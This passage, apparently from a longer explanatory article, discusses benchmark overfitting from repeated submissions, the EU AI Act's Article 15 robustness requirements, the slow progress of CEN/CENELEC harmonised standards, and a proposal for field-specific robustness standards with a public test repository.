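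Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. The danger comes from repeated submissions, not from readers reweighting a finished table, so an evaluator can publish full profiles after submissions close and use new questions in the next round. To track progress across rounds, the evaluator would also have to run some older systems on the new questions. Dynaboard made such reruns easier by having developers submit their models instead of reporting their own scores.

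### What the EU asks for

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a minimum score, which would have given a rating's threshold more authority. As Tamponi and colleagues describe it, Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release also need safeguards against biased outputs that feed back into later behaviour. A composite score of 71.5 therefore can't show on its own whether a system complies.

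The Act leaves the details to *harmonised standards*. Following them is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for most of this work. Tamponi and colleagues reported in November 2025 that their joint committee had published 15 standards and was working on 25 more items. The original deadline of April 2025 had slipped to early 2026.

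Little of this work dealt with robustness in detail. The EU had adopted one part of a series, a technical report giving an overview of ways to assess neural networks. A second part, on mathematical proofs of robustness, existed internationally but not as a European standard. A third part, on deliberate attacks and changes in data, was still being planned.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards won't be enough, because the right test depends on the system's use, data and design. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers tested the network against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

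The example shows how much practice varies, but it doesn't prove that each team picked the right test. An attacker could also target the X-ray system, and the cancer system could make errors at an unfamiliar hospital. A standard for medical imaging might reasonably require both tests.

One proposal is to keep general standards for shared terms and principles, and to add standards for each field that list the disturbances to test. A public repository would provide tests between official updates. For robustness ratings, the field standards could set the scenarios and perhaps the minimum scores, which would give evaluators less freedom to choose them to suit a result.

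Companies could also propose tests for the repository, and they would have a reason to propose ones their own systems pass. Tamponi and colleagues partly guard against this by having the standards bodies maintain the repository and by treating companies' contributions as information rather than official guidance. The standards bodies would still need enough independent experts to notice when a proposed test is too easy.
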